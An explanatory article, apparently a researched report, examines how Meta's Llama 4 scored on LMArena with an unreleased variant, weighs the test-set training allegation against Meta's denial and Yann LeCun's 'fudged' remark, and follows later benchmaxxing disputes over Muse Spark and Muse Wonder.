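| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
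| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire models because of their availability, age, price or score |
| Pair models so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, and Arena reweights the votes |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Up to 80% of battles can still include an unreleased model, because Arena requires at least 20% to be between public models only. Every battle must also include at least one public model. Arena has also dropped its 2025 promise to share all the leaderboard votes, and its current policy offers "a fraction" of the data.

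In 2024, LMSYS said that the leaderboard ran only on gifts with no conditions attached. Arena has since raised $150 million from investors and sells evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks. This gives it a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive, although it allowed such testing long before it began selling evaluations.

The new matching rule would have excluded Meta's entry if Meta had answered truthfully or somebody had noticed the difference. Users noticed it within days in April 2025 because they could run the released weights and compare the answers. With a closed model, a mismatch would be much harder to prove because the developer controls both the tested and public versions and can change the public one at any time.

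## What Meta denied and what LeCun admitted

Meta's launch announcement alone shows that the 1417 score came from an unreleased model. Two other claims about Llama 4 have much less evidence. In April 2025 an anonymous forum user alleged that Meta had trained its models on test sets, meaning the benchmarks' own questions, and Meta denied it. In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit".

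Later coverage often treats these separate accusations as one. *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Meta had initially denied manipulating benchmarks, then quoted LeCun as though he had contradicted the denial. But Meta had denied training on test sets, and LeCun was describing which models the team had tested. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, stated that Meta "later admitted" to tuning unreleased versions for specific tasks to raise its scores. Meta disclosed one such version, for LMArena, on launch day, but the suggestion that there were others comes from LeCun.

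### The forum post and the denial

The allegation about test sets appeared on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America, about a day after the launch. According to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, the poster claimed to be a former Meta employee. In the English translation that FastML reproduced, Meta's leadership "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks during the post-training process" to produce a presentable result by the end of April. The poster said they had resigned over this and had asked Meta to leave their name off Llama 4's technical report.

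In this translation, the leadership only "suggested" blending in the test sets. The author's resignation implies that they thought it had happened, but Beebom went further and said the leadership had mixed them in. The author also wrote that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, had resigned, but that was already public and doesn't show why she left. FastML itself said that nobody knew whether the post was true and that it might be bait.

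Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the generative AI group behind Llama 4, denied on X that Meta had trained on test sets, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that", VentureBeat reported. He was in a position to know, and he made the denial under his own name. But he also had a lot to lose if the allegation was true, and he offered no evidence against it, such as an analysis of how far the training data overlapped with the benchmarks.

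His denial does not cover training on new questions written in the style of a benchmark. A developer can write thousands of these, and training on them may raise the score without using a single test question. Test questions can also get into training data by accident. *Hubble*, a 2025 study of how language models memorise text, notes that this happens because standard test sets are often available online, and it inserts test sets into training data on purpose so that researchers can study the effect. The allegation in the forum post was more serious than an accident, because it concerned post-training, a late stage at which developers deliberately choose much of the material.

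### Why the other claims don't prove it

The Arena score can't come from memorised test answers in the usual sense, because visitors write their own prompts. Even a model trained on old battles has to answer new questions.

Using different models for different benchmarks doesn't require leaked questions either. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 in maths and 60 in coding, while another scores 65 and 75. A developer who reports 80 for maths and 75 for coding has described a model that doesn't exist. This would mislead customers badly, but through selective reporting rather than training on test questions.

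Switching between versions is only weak evidence that the team also trained on the tests. It is a fair reason for suspicion, since a team willing to switch might also be willing to train on the tests, but a team that had already trained one model on all the answers would have had less need to switch.

Because Maverick's weights are public, outsiders can investigate both whether Meta used another model for a published score and whether Maverick memorised benchmark answers. To check for another model, they can run the same benchmark on the public model and see whether it scores lower. This won't detect memorisation, because the public model would also give the memorised answers. To detect that, researchers have to reword the questions or write new ones of similar difficulty and look for a drop in accuracy.

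*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied several such checks to MMLU, the general-knowledge test. A web search found 13.8% of its questions contaminated under a conservative rule. When the researchers tested whether six leading models could reconstruct questions from memory, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation. Accuracy also fell when the researchers reworded the questions. If these figures are roughly right, some memorisation is normal, and finding it in Llama 4 would not show that Meta had deliberately put the questions in its training data.

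Subtler statistical methods measure the probability a model assigns to a text, on the theory that it will be higher for text the model has already seen. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which these signals were weak for modern models and changed with small differences in wording. Meta published Maverick's weights but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can check the data directly.

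No independent test appears to have settled whether Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets. The public evidence is still mainly an anonymous post and a named executive's denial, which is not enough to establish the claim or to clear Meta.

### What LeCun said

LeCun made his remark over lunch in Paris with Heikkilä, a Financial Times journalist. In the interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, which Ars Technica reprinted, he first explains why Meta fell behind. He says Zuckerberg pressed the generative AI group to move faster, communication broke down, and the group passed over new ideas for things that were "essentially safe and proved". Heikkilä then calls Llama 4 a flop, mentions the accusations of gaming benchmarks, and writes that LeCun "admits" the fudging and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

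Only "results were fudged a little bit" is in quotation marks. The part about different models is Heikkilä's summary, although Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* printed it as a direct quotation. The summary is the more specific half of the admission, so a small change in its wording could change how much LeCun admitted.

LeCun may have meant only that Meta used the experimental version on LMArena and another version elsewhere. Careful readers knew about the Arena entry in April 2025, and The Decoder's report on the interview noted that the use of different models had come out almost immediately after the release. Or he may have meant that Meta also switched models among the standard tests of maths, coding and reasoning. That would be new and considerably more serious, but he named no benchmarks, so it is unclear from the interview which he meant.

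LeCun's remark carries some weight because he was Meta's most senior scientist, had worked there for more than a decade, and was confirming something embarrassing about his employer. But he didn't run the team that made Llama 4. He had co-founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, while Al-Dahle led the separate generative AI group, which LeCun calls "they" in the interview. He didn't say whether he had seen the test results himself or heard about them from colleagues.

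LeCun also had reasons to be harsh. He was leaving Meta after what he described as political difficulties, and he was raising money for a start-up based on his view that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. The failure of Meta's language-model team fits that view well. None of this suggests that he made the admission up, and the words "a little bit" suggest he wasn't trying to do as much damage as possible. But his motives are a reason not to infer details beyond what he said.

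Isaac and Metz had already reported the motive in the New York Times six months earlier. Their June 2025 article, *In pursuit of Godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who said the AI team had wanted the models to appear to perform well although they were doing worse than hoped. LeCun mainly added a similar account from a named senior figure. Neither he nor the Times's sources, as quoted, mentioned training on test sets. Their silence is weak evidence against the forum post, since both were discussing how Meta had made Llama 4 look better than it was.

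Heikkilä's article includes no reply from Meta. The closest thing to the company's own account of the episode is Zuckerberg's podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*. When Patel asked why Maverick stood at number 35, Zuckerberg said that tuning a version for the top of the leaderboard had been "relatively easy". He also said that trying too hard to optimise for benchmarks like LMArena "has led us astray", because it had not produced the best product or the most use. This suggests that Meta had some experience of tuning for leaderboards. He did not discuss how Meta had tested Llama 4 on other benchmarks, or who had decided to advertise the Arena score.

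### What happened inside Meta

LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". He said that Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and that many people had left or would leave.

The reporting from 2025 supports much of this. Two people told Isaac and Metz that nobody had briefed Zuckerberg on the customised tests and that he was upset. In May he sidelined Al-Dahle. In June Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Executives also discussed investing less in Llama, although a spokesperson said Meta remained fully committed to it.

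It is less clear what had upset Zuckerberg. *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined "superintelligence"*, also citing the Times, reported that he minded people thinking he was trying to hide the model's poor performance. But publicly, he told Patel that he was "pretty happy with the first set of Llama 4 releases", weeks before he demoted the man responsible for them.

The overhaul had other causes besides the benchmark dispute. According to Isaac and Metz, Meta already knew it was falling behind. Llama 4 had disappointed developers, its voice features were late, and Meta had less experience than its rivals with reinforcement learning. Zuckerberg was emailing outside researchers about jobs around the end of 2024, months before voting on Maverick began. The reorganisation also affected people who had not made Llama 4. According to the blog post *The $70 Billion Question* (2025),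 Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June put FAIR under the new leadership along with the Llama and product teams. The dispute probably weakened Zuckerberg's trust in Al-Dahle's group, but a weak model and an expensive race for talent would explain most of the changes without it.

Meta still kept some of the "sidelined" group's work. Its next major model, Muse Spark, used code and datasets associated with Llama 4, people familiar with the project said in *Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*.

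### How people received Meta's later scores

Muse Spark came out in April 2026 with results close to those of the leading models. Kahn wrote that the model would make Meta competitive again if independent experts could confirm the results, and reminded readers of Llama 4. In *Muse Spark*, a forum thread about the launch, one commenter defended the sceptics as people who "remember the benchmaxxing of llama 4". Benchmaxxing is slang for training a model to do well on benchmarks at the expense of other tasks. Meta had released Maverick's weights but kept Muse Spark's private.

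The charge came up again in October 2026, when Meta released two models called Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, against 46.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. BridgeMind, a developer community, then asked Muse Wonder to program a 3D lava lamp with clear glass and moving lava. The result was a red cylinder, according to *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀* (Zheng Jiamei 郑佳美, 2026). BridgeMind accused Meta of benchmaxxing. Wang replied that the team had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demos and perhaps should have.

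This time customers could get the models that had earned the scores. With *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta gave the two versions separate names and released both on launch day, though only subscribers to its coding product could get the Full version. The critics, rather than Meta, risked mixing up the versions, since BridgeMind tested the ordinary model and some of the best scores belonged to Full. But the difference between versions may not excuse the lamp result, because the two scored almost the same on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1 (78.8 and 79.0).

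Meta had also disclosed in its model card, the document describing a model's tests and limits, that 3D work was a weakness and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had run in different harnesses on SWE-Marathon. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, so the score partly reflects differences between the harnesses. Still, Meta's launch post featured a playable 3D kitchen game that Muse Wonder had built, so a customer who read only the post could easily have expected a decent lava lamp from the model.

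Zheng suggests that a strong coding model might fail at this because reinforcement learning for coding relies on automatic feedback, such as whether a program compiles and passes its tests. A program can pass these checks and still draw opaque glass and motionless lava, so the model also needs to look at the picture and correct it. A model could be poor at this without having memorised any benchmark.

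Meta's launch post addressed benchmaxxing by comparing scores on the kinds of tasks it had targeted in post-training with scores on tasks it had not. It found that Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than expected from the trend for an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and untargeted tasks can vary in how closely they resemble what a model has practised. Zheng points out that an unfamiliar code repository is still close to what a coding model has practised, while a lava lamp is much further away. Zheng proposes keeping the harness fixed and testing tasks progressively further from that practice, starting with bugs in unfamiliar code, then unfamiliar programming tools, then visual tasks with no ready-made checks. A steep drop in scores at the first step would be much better evidence of benchmaxxing than one poor result on the lava lamp.
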